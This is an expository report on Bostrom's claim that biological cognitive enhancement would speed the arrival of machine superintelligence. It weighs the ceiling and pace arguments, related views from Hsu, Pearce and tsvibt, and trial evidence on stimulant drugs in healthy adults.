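# Biological cognitive enhancement as an accelerator of machine intelligence

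## The claim that smarter people would bring machine intelligence sooner

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises people's mental abilities above what they would otherwise have been. Sandberg and Bostrom (2006) describe it as the amplification or extension of the mind's core capacities. This definition is broad enough to include schooling and coffee. Biological enhancement is the kind that acts on the brain itself, through nutrition, drugs or genes.

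In the 2010s, several writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably final disaster) asked how biological enhancement would affect the development of artificial intelligence. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, answered in 2014 that smarter people would be better at computer science and so would sooner build machines that surpass them. This differs from the natural picture of a race in which people either get smart enough to stay ahead of their machines or fail to. This report uses its own label, the accelerator claim, for this view, which is mostly Bostrom's.

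### Superintelligence, IQ and the control problem

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It need not be a computer. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compared five paths to one:

- **Artificial intelligence.** Programmers build a thinking machine. Bostrom thought superintelligence might plausibly arrive this way first, but saw no rigorous way to tell how long the path was.
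- **Whole brain emulation.** Engineers scan a brain in fine detail and run the result on a computer. This needs better tools more than new theory, so he expected it to work eventually. He also expected half-finished emulations to give AI researchers what they needed to finish first.
- **Biological cognition.** Drugs or, much more powerfully, genetic selection improve the brain. He called this clearly feasible, but slow, and likely to yield only weak forms of superintelligence.
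- **Brain-computer interfaces.** Surgeons implant electronics in the brain. He thought this an unlikely source of superintelligence. The eyes already deliver data quickly, and the hard part is making sense of it.
- **Networks and organizations.** People think better together, with better tools and institutions. He expected gains here to come soonest, since they were already happening, and to be narrower than the biological ones.

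Most estimates of gains from biological enhancement are in IQ points. Test makers scale IQ so that the population's mean is 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 scores above 130 and about one in 740 above 145. The scale gives a person's standing relative to other people and has no natural zero, so someone at 150 is not 50% more intelligent than someone at 100. It also means very little beyond the range of people who have lived, and some of the scenarios in this literature fall outside that range.

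The control problem, which later writers usually call alignment, is the problem of ensuring that a superintelligent system does what its makers intend. It is relevant to the accelerator claim because a technology that brings superintelligence sooner may leave less time to solve the problem.

### What Bostrom wrote

The best-known statement of this claim is Bostrom's, near the end of the discussion of biology in chapter 2. He grants that machines have far greater ultimate potential than brains, but writes on page 44 that even fairly moderate enhancement "could accelerate science and technology", including progress toward machine intelligence and stronger forms of biological enhancement. He asks what would happen to AI research if the average person were the intellectual peer of Alan Turing or John von Neumann, two founders of computing, and if millions of people far surpassed every genius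 of the past.

Moderate enhancement, such as five or ten extra IQ points spread over some fraction of one generation, might bring machine intelligence noticeably sooner, but that claim needs its own argument. It does not follow from the fact that a planet of von Neumanns would do computer science faster. Almost anyone will agree with that, but such a population would be unlike any that has existed.

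On page 50, Bostrom returns to this point while summing up the five paths. He writes that several paths need not lead to several destinations. Even if another form of intelligence amplification came first, machine intelligence would still matter, because enhanced people or better organizations "would accelerate scientific and technological developments" and so potentially hasten emulation and AI. In the same chapter, he says he sees no reason to think that unaided humans are not clever enough to create machine intelligence. But if they were not, enhanced humans might still manage it, and enhancement would then make machine intelligence possible rather than just bring it sooner.

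Bostrom makes the claim most bluntly in an article he wrote for The Conversation in the same year. The article also covers five routes, but not the same five as the book's. Four are ways of making a machine think: borrowing principles from the brain, working from pure mathematics, applying brute computing force, and copying a brain outright. On the fifth, "indirect" route, people first enhance their own biology and improve their institutions, and then build the machine. All five routes therefore end in machine superintelligence. Bostrom denies that biological enhancement would let people keep up with machines. He says it "would hasten the day when machines overtake us", because smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science.

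In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) had already called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. He wanted people to pursue enhancement vigorously, whether through drugs, genetics, education or better scientific institutions. He also thought machines might eventually displace brains as the main seat of intelligence on Earth. If brain power limits the rate of invention, and AI is an invention, then more brain power should bring AI sooner. The essay contains both premises, but Bostrom did not draw this conclusion until later.

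### Three propositions in one

The accelerator claim bundles together three propositions that can be true or false separately:

1. Biological enhancement would make AI arrive sooner.
2. Enhanced humans would not get to superintelligence ahead of machines, or stay ahead of them.
3. Enhancement may be worth having anyway.

Bostrom makes this claim explicitly, but with varying confidence. In the book, he writes that enhancement "could" accelerate AI and "potentially" hastens it, while in the article he writes that it "would". He never estimates how much sooner machine intelligence would arrive, and comes closest in The Conversation, where he says the transition might happen "somewhat earlier than otherwise".

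The second is also explicit, but it covers two different ideas. One is that the best possible machine can process far more information than the best possible brain. Bostrom states this in the article without arguing for it, but gives some reasons in the 2009 essay, where he points out that machines can run faster than neurons and are easy to copy. The other idea is about which arrives first. A higher limit does not settle that, because the route with the lower limit may still reach a given level sooner. In the book, Bostrom stresses that genetically selected children take two decades or more to grow up, so biological progress cannot be as abrupt as progress in machines might be. Readers at the time understood this argument. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, describes Bostrom as defending AI over human enhancement as the most plausible route. *SRG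 4*, the October 2014 instalment of the researcher Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, says in summary that most of the paths probably lead to machine superintelligence in the end.

Bostrom states the third proposition explicitly in the article, where he judges that a more competent generation of builders would, on balance, be worth the earlier arrival of machine intelligence. In chapter 2 of the book, he says only that enhancement might help people anticipate risks and design safer machines, and he leaves the full assessment for chapter 14.

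In the thesis that enhancement would *mainly* speed up AI and would not compete with it, the reconstructed part is mostly the word "mainly". Bostrom does not say this in one sentence. The closest he gets is on page 51, where he expects better networks and organizations to play "an enabling role similar to that of biological cognitive enhancement", which describes an accelerator well. But he also thought that biology could reach at least weak forms of superintelligence by itself, and that anyone thinking about the second half of the century had to consider whole populations of enhanced voters and scientists. If AI turned out to be very late, biology would look much more like a separate path to superintelligence.

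The first proposition also depends on timing. Bostrom added up the delays and concluded that genetic enhancement was unlikely to affect society much before the middle of the century. In the article he cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% probability to human-level machine intelligence by 2050. On those estimates, there is a roughly even chance that AI arrives before there are enough enhanced adults to speed it up. He seems to have recognized this, since he says enhanced cohorts would play a growing role "especially" if machine intelligence comes after mid-century. So the accelerator claim, at least for genetic methods, always depended on AI arriving late. Drugs and nutrition are different because they can work on people who are already born, including adults.

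Someone who accepts the first two propositions and rejects the third ought to want enhancement slowed down. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives one argument on each side of that dispute. The argument for slowing enhancement is that enhancement adds to existential risk to the extent that it is a path to superintelligence. The argument against is that enhancement prepares people for superintelligence by helping them with the control problem. The first argument is too loose, because enhancement could be a path in two ways. If the enhanced people themselves become superintelligent, the danger is in them. If the accelerator claim is right, the danger is in what they build. In that case the same smarter people appear in both arguments, as builders of the machines and as people working on the control problem.

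### Where the idea came from

The underlying argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought building the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, or both.

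Good's loop begins once the designer is a machine, but it relies on the premise that better designers make better machines, which applies to any kind of designer. Applied one step earlier, while the designers are still people, that premise leads to something close to the accelerator claim.

A commenter in *SRG 4* rewrote Good's paragraph with "person" in place of "machine" and asked whether the argument still worked. Another participant thought it did, with the same caveats as the original. Others were less sure, objecting that a person three standard deviations above von Neumann would still not have time to become expert in every field, and that a wasp could far surpass all other wasps and be nowhere near able to build a computer, let alone a greater intelligence. These are decent objections to an explosion of ever-smarter people, but they weaken the accelerator claim much less, because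 an enhanced person needs to be good at only one existing field to speed up AI.

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge named four ways greater-than-human intelligence might appear: computers that wake up, computer networks that wake up together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based that forecast on the trend in computer hardware, which he said drives only the first three of these, so the forecast did not depend on biological improvement.

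Vinge also wrote at length about "intelligence amplification", a phrase that later literature uses differently. He meant mostly better interfaces, networks and teams of people with computers. He thought this was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. This is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's second proposition. He says little about the first, beyond remarking that advances in AI will often be useful for amplification "and vice versa". He had also hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but came to doubt it because enhanced individuals would make "a rather sinister elite", carrying millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

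Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full time on AI risk, gave a reason to expect machines to improve faster than people. In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that people improve themselves only in a limited sense. They learn, practise and build on earlier discoveries, but their brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. An AI could rewrite the system that does its thinking, and might therefore become more intelligent extremely fast. Biological enhancement also tries to change the brain itself, but if it works through genes, each round takes a generation.

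A modest form of this claim was in print by 2012. In the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon included drugs that make scientists more effective among the developments that might speed up the arrival of AI. In the same volume, the philosopher David Pearce argued in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that he expected people to edit their own genetic source code repeatedly, using narrow AI to debug the genome, until they became superintelligent themselves. He agreed that brains and machines would speed each other up, but disagreed about which would become superintelligent.

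The third proposition has lasted longest. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) argues that human intelligence amplification, the usual name in the 2020s for large enhancement, is likely to lower existential risk. The argument rests partly on deference to Yudkowsky, who, according to tsvibt, now proposes amplification as a main way out of the danger, perhaps the main one, provided that somebody first delays AI for a while. Bostrom's version relied on AI already being far enough away, without such a delay.

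### The links in the chain

Bostrom's one clause about smarter humans and computer science is short for a longer causal story, and each step of it can fail.

1. **Ability.** Some method has to raise mental ability by a useful amount, in enough people, and those people have to be at work before AI arrives. A large gain that comes too late contributes nothing to the date.
2. **Research.** The extra ability has to become extra research. Enhanced people must go into fields that matter for AI, or into the sciences that feed those fields, and must get more done there than the people they replace.
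3. **Date.** The extra research has to move the date. If computing power or money is what holds AI back, cleverer researchers buy less time than their cleverness suggests. There was some early doubt about this link in general: Brundage reports that Grace, looking at other technologies, found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between funding and later rates of progress.
4. **Safety.** For the third proposition, smarter builders must gain more on the control problem than everyone loses through having less time to work on it.

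The first three links multiply to give the time saved. If enhancement raises research output by a tenth, but only in the last five years before AI arrives, it can save at most about half a year, however brilliant the enhanced individuals are. The fourth link determines whether enhancement is desirable overall. For the same half-year saved, enhancement is worth funding if it makes the builders of AI sufficiently more careful, but should be delayed if it only makes them faster.

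## Why enhanced humans were not expected to outrun machines

Bostrom thinks enhanced people would not beat machines because machines could eventually become far better than any brain and could improve faster along the way.

### The ceiling argument

The argument for a ceiling on enhanced humans starts with hardware. In his 2014 book, Bostrom pointed out that transistors operate ten million times faster than neurons. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* also gives a figure of ten million. Bostrom's 2009 essay gave a lower figure, one million, for artificial neurons compared with biological ones. A nerve impulse or a signal across a synapse takes about a millisecond, so a brain can perform at most about a thousand basic operations a second in sequence.

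These ratios compare individual components, and a neuron may do much more work than a transistor. Suppose a processor runs a billion cycles a second and a neuron fires a hundred times a second. The processor is then ten million times faster. If it needs a thousand successive cycles to imitate one firing, it is still ten thousand times faster. A machine with enough of these processors to imitate all the neurons at once would do a year of human thinking in less than an hour.

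But computers already had this advantage in 2014, and they were still far from general intelligence. Fast parts do not produce a mind, though a mind made from them would probably think quickly once somebody worked out how to build it.

*Superintelligence 5*, another instalment of Grace's reading group, lists the other advantages Bostrom gave for machines. Signals between components could travel about two million times faster than signals between neurons, and a skull does not limit a machine's size. Engineers can edit software easily without damaging it, and copies of a program may be able to share memories. In a comparison with enhanced humans, copying matters more than the kind of designer I. J. Good described. Raising one von Neumann takes two decades, but a program of equal ability can run on as many computers as its owner can afford. Each copy also starts with everything its predecessors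 knew, according to Bostrom's 2009 essay, whereas an enhanced child still has to be taught.

The same summary concedes that nobody knows how intelligent a brain or a machine could get, but the argument requires only that the limit for machines be higher. If a machine can do whatever a brain does, it can do it faster and in many copies. Bostrom's best support for that premise is whole brain emulation. He wrote in The Conversation that a good enough emulation could in principle keep all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality.

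He still granted that biology could probably reach "weak forms of superintelligence". He thought genetic methods might eventually make the average newborn smarter than anyone who has ever lived, and the most capable newborns smarter still. Evolution had greatly increased intelligence between the apes and humans without foresight, and he saw no reason to think it had stopped at the biological limit. He thought it more likely that humans were the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilization, since they started one as soon as they could.

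*Superintelligence 5* distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, based on speed, on numbers and organization, and on quality, which means doing intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do. Enhanced people could plausibly qualify through quality or as a well-organized population. They would still think at roughly the speed of neurons, and nobody could copy them, so "weak" seems a fair description. Bostrom also thought that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a weak biological one could build a strong digital one. His concession therefore does little to undermine the accelerator claim.

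A participant in *SRG 4* proposed that a team of humans with ever better narrow AI would have no upper limit. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. That reply seems right. The team might for a long time stay ahead of any machine working alone, but enhancing its human members would account for less and less of its lead.

### The pace argument

*Superintelligence 6*, on Bostrom's fourth chapter, gives the equation he used to compare rates of improvement:

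rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Better diet has steeply diminishing returns. Drugs also have diminishing returns, though Bostrom thought some easy gains might remain because few people had looked for them. Genetic enhancement should get easier as methods improve and then harder again. The recalcitrance of AI algorithms is difficult to judge, but that of hardware may be low because a project with money can buy more.

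The time children take to grow up does not fit well into this fraction. If governments doubled spending on genetic enhancement, the laboratory work might finish sooner, but the children would take just as long to become scientists. Childhood is better treated as a fixed delay added to the equation's result. Bostrom estimated that an enhanced generation would take 20 to 25 years to start being productive. Even if the laboratory work took no time, a century would have room for only four or five rounds in which enhanced scientists invent better enhancement for their successors, whereas software has no comparable minimum delay.

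Some proposed methods would fit many rounds of genetic selection into the laboratory before anyone is born, so the first strongly enhanced generation might be a very large jump. The usual claim that every biological improvement has to wait for a generation is therefore slightly too strong. Only enhanced people's own contributions to the next improvement have to wait that long.

*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), a blog post, applies the argument to current technology. It allows 15 to 30 years to make genetic enhancement work on a large scale, at least another 20 for the children to grow up, and some more years for them to solve anything important. The total is at least 40 to 50 years or so, whereas the post treats ten years as a long forecast for AI.

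The post also treats time, rather than money, as the main obstacle. It assumes a cost of about $100,000 per enhanced child, roughly the present price of IVF and surrogacy. At that price, a trillion dollars, the order of magnitude of spending on data centers, would pay for ten million children a year, about as many as are born in China. The price is a guess, since nobody has ever run the process, but even if it is right, the spending would produce no additional twenty-year-olds for twenty years. Very high ability would shorten the wait by a few years at most, according to the post, since even most historical prodigies made their major contributions in their twenties.

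Enhancing adults would avoid the wait. In a 2026 *FAQ*, tsvibt concedes that genetic enhancement is almost useless against the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) if AGI arrives within 15 years, but doubts that large gains in adults would come much sooner. Geneticists can learn which variants go with high intelligence by studying people who are already alive. But someone testing a new brain implant or gene therapy has to try it on a volunteer and wait perhaps a year for one data point. Adult brains are also much less flexible than children's, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make them hard to reach. tsvibt expects this research to take decades unless there is an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

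Bostrom similarly thought that drugs and gene therapy for adults could in theory avoid the generational lag, but would be harder to perfect and less likely to have dramatic effects. The pace argument therefore depends on the methods that might produce superintelligent people being slow and the quick ones having small effects. This is true as far as anyone knows, but a drug that raised IQ by 40 points would invalidate most of the argument.

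The argument also depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's three scenarios: minutes to days, months or years, and decades or centuries. Bostrom thought the two faster transitions more likely, and neither leaves time for a generation to grow up. During the slowest, children conceived when AI first matched humans could be adults well before it far surpassed them. Grace wrote that she did not think Bostrom's argument for a relatively fast transition held. Anyone who agrees with her has reason to expect enhanced people to play a larger role, and perhaps to stay ahead of AI for a time.

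### Arriving first and staying ahead

In 2014, the steps to biological enhancement were fairly well understood but slow, while nobody knew how far off superintelligent AI was. Biology could therefore produce superintelligence first if AI was far enough off. Suppose that unenhanced programmers would have needed until 2150 to build a superintelligent machine, and that genetic enhancement produced weakly superintelligent people by 2090. Those people would come first, and the ceiling argument would become relevant only afterwards, because they would presumably build the machine well before 2150 and it would then overtake them.

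In that scenario, enhanced people reach superintelligence before machines but do not stay ahead, and enhancement makes AI arrive decades earlier. If AI instead arrives in 2040, machines reach superintelligence well before enhanced people, but genetic enhancement has not sped up their development, because the enhanced children are still at school or not yet born.

The accelerator claim is harder to defend than it looks, because the earlier AI arrives, the less likely enhanced humans are to outrun it, but also the less they can do to speed it up. For genetic methods, enhanced humans can speed up AI without outrunning it only if AI comes late enough for enhanced adults to work on it and before they become superintelligent themselves. That window could be several decades wide, since the first enhanced cohorts might be very clever but not superintelligent.

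*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* gives a reason to think that biology would rarely come first even in a slower world. Society would want ways to monitor and correct people much cleverer than everyone else, which would take great advances in neuroscience. But anyone who could read and adjust a brain in such detail could probably also copy one into a computer, or extract its algorithms and run those. The post concludes that biological superintelligence arrives well before AGI in only a narrow range of scenarios. This is a good argument against waiting for a full science of the brain before enhancing anyone. It is weaker against embryo selection, which parents might use without the neuroscience because it needs statistical links between genes and test scores but little understanding of how the brain works.

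Bostrom doubted that only enhanced people would be clever enough to build machine intelligence. If they were, enhancement would be a precondition of AI rather than an accelerator, because AI would have no arrival date without enhancement to compare with. The view that enhancement leads to machine intelligence would then hold even more strongly.

### Hsu's feedback loop

Stephen Hsu, a physicist who founded the Cognitive Genomics Lab at the Chinese sequencing organization BGI, came closer to believing that AI needed better human brains. In *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* (Nautilus, 2015), he described creating AI as a search through an effectively infinite space of possible programs. Evolution had found intelligence by brute force over billions of years, and Hsu thought people were overconfident about doing the same because they see intelligence all around them. He also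 suspected that researchers were already near the limits of what human brains can understand. Deep neural networks worked, but there was little theory to explain why, and he found it hard to imagine improving them systematically without understanding them better.

That last prediction has held up badly, since unenhanced people have improved neural networks enormously without understanding them in detail. Even tsvibt, who argues that AGI may still be far off, accepts that capabilities have risen rapidly. So there is much less reason now than when Hsu wrote to suspect that building AI requires biologically enhanced humans.

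Hsu's positive proposal does not depend on it. He expected smarter people to speed up machine intelligence, as the accelerator claim holds, but he also expected machine intelligence to help make people smarter. People would invent better machine learning, which would make it easier to work out which genes affect intelligence, and parents would use that knowledge to have smarter children, who would improve machine learning further. Hsu was already using machine learning to predict traits from genomes. As evidence that exceptional minds advance machines, he cited Turing and von Neumann, whose work led to computers that store their programs in memory. If a few such people could do that much for computing, more of them should do more.

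Hsu replied to the pace argument in two ways. He expected advances in reading and editing genomes to make biological progress rapid too. He also thought that ethical concerns would slow machine progress once machines reached human level, because rebooting a sentient being is a more serious matter than rebooting an operating system. Neither reply is very convincing. Faster genomics would shorten the laboratory work but not the time children take to grow up, and anyone with scruples about altering a sentient program will probably also have them about editing embryos.

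His timeline is also tight. Hsu wrote that by 2050 we would probably have begun engineering people smarter than any genius in history, and that the people designing machines in 2050 would be smarter too. But a designer at work in 2050 has to be conceived by about 2030. If the first strongly enhanced children were conceived in 2045, they would start work between 2065 and 2070. The experts in the poll he cites expected human-level AI around 2050 and superhuman AI less than 30 years later. On that forecast, which Hsu thought optimistic, his loop would complete only about half a cycle before superhuman AI arrived.

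He disagreed with Bostrom less than his title suggests. He guessed that a full set of favourable gene variants might correspond to an IQ of over 1,000, far outside the range where IQ has any meaning. He still described enhanced humans as driving change for the next hundred years and then being "perhaps eventually surpassed". He accepted something like the ceiling argument and differed from Bostrom mainly over how long enhanced people would matter before machines reached that ceiling.

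Pearce, who expected people to become superintelligent by rewriting their own genes, opens his paper by contrasting slow genetic evolution with fast progress in AI. His answer is to replace evolution with deliberate editing. If adults could edit themselves repeatedly, they wouldn't have to wait a generation for each improvement, and the argument that biology is too slow would be much weaker. His answer therefore depends heavily on methods that work in adults, which Bostrom and tsvibt both expected to be difficult.

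### Trying to get biology there first

Some people accept that machines are ahead but want enhanced biological minds to come first. Bouchard (2023), in *Biological superintelligence*, proposed creating superhuman minds that work much like human brains before anyone creates AGI. This would avoid the control problem, since there would be no alien machine to control. Bouchard hoped that AI more capable than GPT-4 but still short of AGI could speed up the necessary science.

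Bouchard, however, uses "biological" to include non-organic systems. The term covers brain implants and engineered brains, but also whole brain emulations and software that roughly imitates the brain's architecture. Bostrom classes emulations and brain-like software as machine intelligence, so the ceiling argument does not apply to them, and their success would not show that enhanced humans can outrun machines. AI could also help enhancement, but a system good enough to speed up neuroscience would probably speed up AI research too, where experiments are shorter and researchers do not have to wait for children to grow up.

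A commenter on *Biological superintelligence* thought it was too late for the plan. The commenter believed the general consensus was that neither emulation nor good brain implants were likely before AGI, but had no citations to hand. The commenter had heard less about genetically engineered brains, and thought them feasible but probably too slow. The delays in the pace argument also suggest that engineered brains would be too slow, but they do not establish whether emulations would be.

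Even if enhanced humans outran machines, the control problem might remain. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* argues that enhanced people would pose a worse one. Humans are known to want power and status, and clever ones can plan betrayals. Developers can inspect an AI's reasoning, return it to an earlier state, or retrain it and copy the result. They can do none of this with a person, and each enhanced person would turn out differently. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because it focuses more on which tools developers have than on how well they work. Societies also have long experience restraining talented people but none restraining superintelligent machines. Still, the comparison shows that biological enhancement is not necessarily safe. According to the post, biology's one real advantage is that it is slow, since the birth of the first enhanced cohort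 would give everyone else ten to twenty years' warning.

### Whether enhancement would reduce the demand for AI

In the 2025 post on human intelligence amplification (HIA), tsvibt questions the argument's assumption so far that people will do AI research as fast as they can. The main public case for AGI is that it would bring abundance, such as cures for diseases, longer lives, cheap energy and better films. If millions of human geniuses were already providing these things, there would be less reason to gamble on a machine that might kill everyone. People who wanted AGI for other reasons would also find building it harder to justify in public.

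Enhancement might not accelerate AI, because it could reduce the demand for AI while increasing the supply of people able to build it. The date of AI's arrival would depend on which effect was larger.

A commenter on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, did not believe in the demand effect. The commenter argued that developers are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper than the smartest humans, easier to control, better at solving problems and available much sooner. Fear of a shortage of people with high IQs was not, in the commenter's view, a motive. Most of the developers' reasons restate the ceiling and pace arguments from a buyer's point of view. A company can own a program and run a thousand copies of it overnight, which it cannot do with a genius. Ease of control is different, because people who worry about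 the control problem think developers are wrong to expect it.

tsvibt answered that the target was the political argument over a ban. A single company asked to stop can say that somebody else will build AGI anyway. That excuse does not work against a global ban, so opponents of a ban fall back on what AI could do for humanity, such as curing cancer. Enhancement would let supporters of the ban reply that humans can do it too, on a reasonable schedule and without the risk of extinction. This is a better argument than the one about developers' motives, but it is also narrower, because it works only where a ban is already a serious possibility.

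By 2026, tsvibt's *FAQ* described the effect as "presumably not very large", because many developers presumably want money, power or status and would find another justification. It adds that the influence of a society's hopes for its long-term future is hard to bound in either direction. In the comments, a reader suggested that the effect might also work through birth rates, since low birth rates are one motive for building AGI and parents less worried about their children's prospects might have more children. tsvibt thought this might make a smallish contribution. Another reader doubted even that, arguing that parents would still compete for the same scarce prestigious jobs.

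The demand effect could begin sooner than the supply effect. Enhanced researchers cannot speed up AI until they have grown up, whereas a credible plan for enhancement might weaken the case for AGI as soon as people believe in it. If genetic enhancement had any effect on AI in the first twenty years or so, it would therefore be to slow AI down by reducing demand for AGI. But a promise of geniuses in the 2050s would have to compete with AI products that people can already buy.

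## Drugs and nutrition: small gains for many people at once

In *Three Ways to Advance Science* (2008), a short piece for the *Nature* podcast, Bostrom imagined a cheap and completely safe drug that improves all-round cognitive performance by 1%. Someone who took it would hardly notice. But if all 10 million of the world's scientists took it, he argued, science would speed up by roughly as much as adding 100,000 scientists would. Unlike genetically selected children, the users would already be working, so AI researchers could benefit the same week.

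### The arithmetic of the 1% drug

Multiplying 10,000,000 by 0.01 gives 100,000, so Bostrom concluded that the drug's inventor would contribute 100,000 times as much each year as the average scientist, which even Einstein or Darwin could not match. His point was that the drug would help every scientist, whereas relativity theory helps cosmologists but is of little use to a geneticist.

The multiplication assumes that research output is proportional to ability. A 1% gain in IQ is meaningless because the IQ scale has no natural zero, so it makes more sense to define the gain as each scientist getting 1% more research done. Output is then proportional to ability by definition, but it becomes hard to tell whether any real drug produces such a gain, because trials usually measure test scores rather than research.

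Bostrom also assumed that everyone takes the drug and that it harms nobody. If half of all scientists took it, on half of their working days, the gain would shrink to the equivalent of 25,000 scientists. A 1% gain is worth about two days in a 220-day working year, so a drug that caused each user two extra days of illness or bad sleep a year would cancel that gain.

The remaining assumption is that nothing else, such as a shortage of equipment, holds research back. The comparison with 100,000 new scientists might still hold if equipment were short, because the new scientists would have to wait for it too. But enhancement can accelerate machine intelligence only if research speeds up, which the comparison does not guarantee.

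80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, published a slightly different version in 2012 as *3 Ways to Advance Science*. This version describes the drug as worth "at least" 100,000 scientists and adds that the true effect is probably much greater, without explaining why. One possible reason is that a small rise in a population's average cognitive ability makes exceptional people disproportionately more common, though this applies better to a change in the whole population than to a pill for people who are already scientists.

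### Stimulants in healthy adults

The nearest real equivalents are stimulants that doctors prescribe for other purposes. Methylphenidate, best known as Ritalin, and d-amphetamine treat attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Modafinil keeps people with narcolepsy awake.

Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, wrote that studies of biomedical enhancement typically reported gains of 10–20% on some test task. That is ten to twenty times what the thought experiment requires if the gain carries over to real work, which they thought unclear. A drug might improve performance on the tested tasks while subtly worsening it on others. But they thought drugs had broader benefits than memory tricks, which can improve performance on one narrow task by 1,000%. A drug that improved working memory would help with everything that relies on it.

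Evidence since then has given little support to the hope of broad gains. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled 47 studies that compared one of the three drugs with a placebo in healthy, rested adults. They measured each effect by subtracting the average placebo score from the average drug score and dividing by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one.

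| Drug | Studies | Overall effect in SDs (95% confidence interval) | Abilities with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | Updating the contents of working memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), holding back automatic responses (0.27) |
| D-amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | None |

An effect of 0.12 moves someone from the middle of the placebo group to about the 55th percentile, and 0.21 to about the 58th. Roberts and colleagues had chosen 0.2 as the smallest effect of interest, and modafinil's overall effect was significantly below it. D-amphetamine's estimated effect is the same as methylphenidate's, and its confidence interval runs from slight harm to a nearly moderate benefit, so the data don't support the conclusion by Roberts and colleagues that it produces no improvement.

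The studies tested narrow abilities, so multiplying these effects by 15 to get two or three IQ points would be misleading. A drug that keeps people alert through a dull test can raise their scores without making them better at reasoning.

The true effects may be even smaller, because Roberts and colleagues could not get usable data from another 22 papers, many of which reported no effect. They also analysed only single doses or the first day of a longer course, but the scientists in Bostrom's example would presumably take the drug for years.

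Other trials had similar results. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, tested methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine and found only a few, fairly small benefits, each confined to particular abilities. Setionago (2025), in *Ritalin improves numeric memory but not overall cognition in non-ADHD adults*, reports on a study in which a low dose of methylphenidate made people more accurate on some memory tasks but did not improve their overall cognition.

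The food supplement creatine once looked more promising. Grace wrote in *SRG 4* that the independent researcher Gwern Branwen would not be surprised if it gave normal people three extra IQ points. But the review *Creatine and cognitive function* reports that regulators have since found too little evidence that it improves cognition in healthy people.

### Harder problems

Defenders of these drugs reasonably reply that the tests are too easy. In PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015), researchers who had reviewed the modafinil literature pointed out that healthy people already do so well on many simple tests that they have little room to improve. Once the researchers allowed for this ceiling, modafinil's benefits looked stronger and covered more abilities. If they are right, difficult tasks should show the benefit more clearly.

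Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested three drugs on a difficult task. Forty adults aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions, at least a week apart, and at each one took methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil or a placebo without knowing which. They then tried to solve knapsack problems, in which they had to choose the most valuable set from 10 or 12 items of different weights and values without exceeding a weight limit. Twelve items allow 4,096 combinations, and taking the items with the most value for their weight often misses the best one.

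Participants found the best answer about half of the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The value they packed fell slightly on the drugs, by about 0.3% of the best possible on a direct reading of the statistical model's coefficient. They also worked harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. Modafinil's effect on time was smaller and not statistically significant.

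Bowman and colleagues describe this as more effort of lower quality, because each move of an item in or out of the knapsack added less value on average. Part of that is arithmetic, since people who make more moves and reach about the same final value must gain less per move. The better evidence is that participants' first full knapsack on the drugs had fewer items in common with the best possible one. They seem to have started less systematically and then spent the extra time making up for it.

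The most worrying result for anyone who hopes to speed up science this way is that people whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to be below average on each of the drugs, while weaker performers tended to be above average. Regression to the mean could weaken the link between people's scores in two sessions but would not by itself reverse it. The study tested forty volunteers recruited on a campus on knapsack problems, so its results may not apply to AI researchers doing scientific work. But if research depends heavily on its strongest people, a drug could slow it down without changing average scores.

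The participants also took standard laboratory tests of reaction time, planning, spatial memory and self-control. A drug's effect on a person's test scores did not predict its effect on how well that person solved the knapsack problems. Much of the evidence in the meta-analysis comes from such tests, so its averages may be a poor guide to how the drugs affect difficult work.

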